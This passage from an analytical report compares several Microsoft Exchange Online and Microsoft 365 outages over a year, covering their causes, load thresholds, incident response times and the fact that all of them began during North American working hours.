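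The two failures still had different underlying causes, since the July defect didn't exist in January. Removing it therefore doesn't remove the risk that lost capacity and uneven traffic will cause another long failure. The January outage also makes Microsoft's statement that November's conditions were within normal limits less reassuring. The loss of capacity may have been much larger in January, but the company had recently seen how serious this kind of problem could become.

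After January, Microsoft told customers it was reviewing "service load activity and thresholds". A threshold here is the load at which operators or their software should act, for example by moving traffic or refusing some of it. Microsoft may have done this review well and still missed November's danger, because a threshold that was correct in the spring would have been too high once the July change reduced each large server's capacity. The mistake would then have been not remeasuring the thresholds after the change.

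In January, Microsoft also said it was reviewing how it handled incidents so that it could resolve future ones faster, and this promise is easier to judge. The November outage lasted 2.4 times as long as January's, and according to Silver's account, engineers couldn't keep a shared view of the evidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because November's failure was larger and harder to reverse, but any improvements from the January review weren't enough.

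In March, heavy traffic slowed the sign-in page for Copilot on the web, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Exchange Online outage blocked mailbox access before Microsoft restored service*. This was a much smaller problem than November's, but it was another warning that the infrastructure had trouble handling load.

Another outage began on 31 August, ten weeks before November's. Messageware, a security-software company, reports that a problem with Exchange Online's authentication settings spread to Teams, file storage, Copilot and other services, and that full recovery took about 48 hours, longer than in November. Henderson's claim that so many customers had never been without email for so long can still be true, because the August outage may have affected fewer people or left more functions working.

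George Mason University's undated notice, *Issues with accessing Microsoft 365 Email Services (Exchange Online)*, probably describes the August outage, since the same services failed in much the same order. It lists Copilot prompts that needed email content among those that may have failed, along with problems in Teams calendars and in software that used Microsoft Graph to reach Exchange Online. Customers therefore probably saw much of November's pattern in August, with calendar and AI functions failing when the mailbox service they depended on failed.

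All five of these major outages, including November's, began between 15:45 and 20:00 UTC, during the North American working day. Heavy traffic may be part of the reason, but engineers in the United States also make many of their changes at those hours, and outages attract more attention when American offices are open. If traffic is the main reason, Microsoft could reduce the risk by waiting until after the peak to take servers offline for maintenance. If faulty changes are the main reason, making changes at quieter hours would reduce the number of people affected, but engineers would have to do more of the repairs at night.
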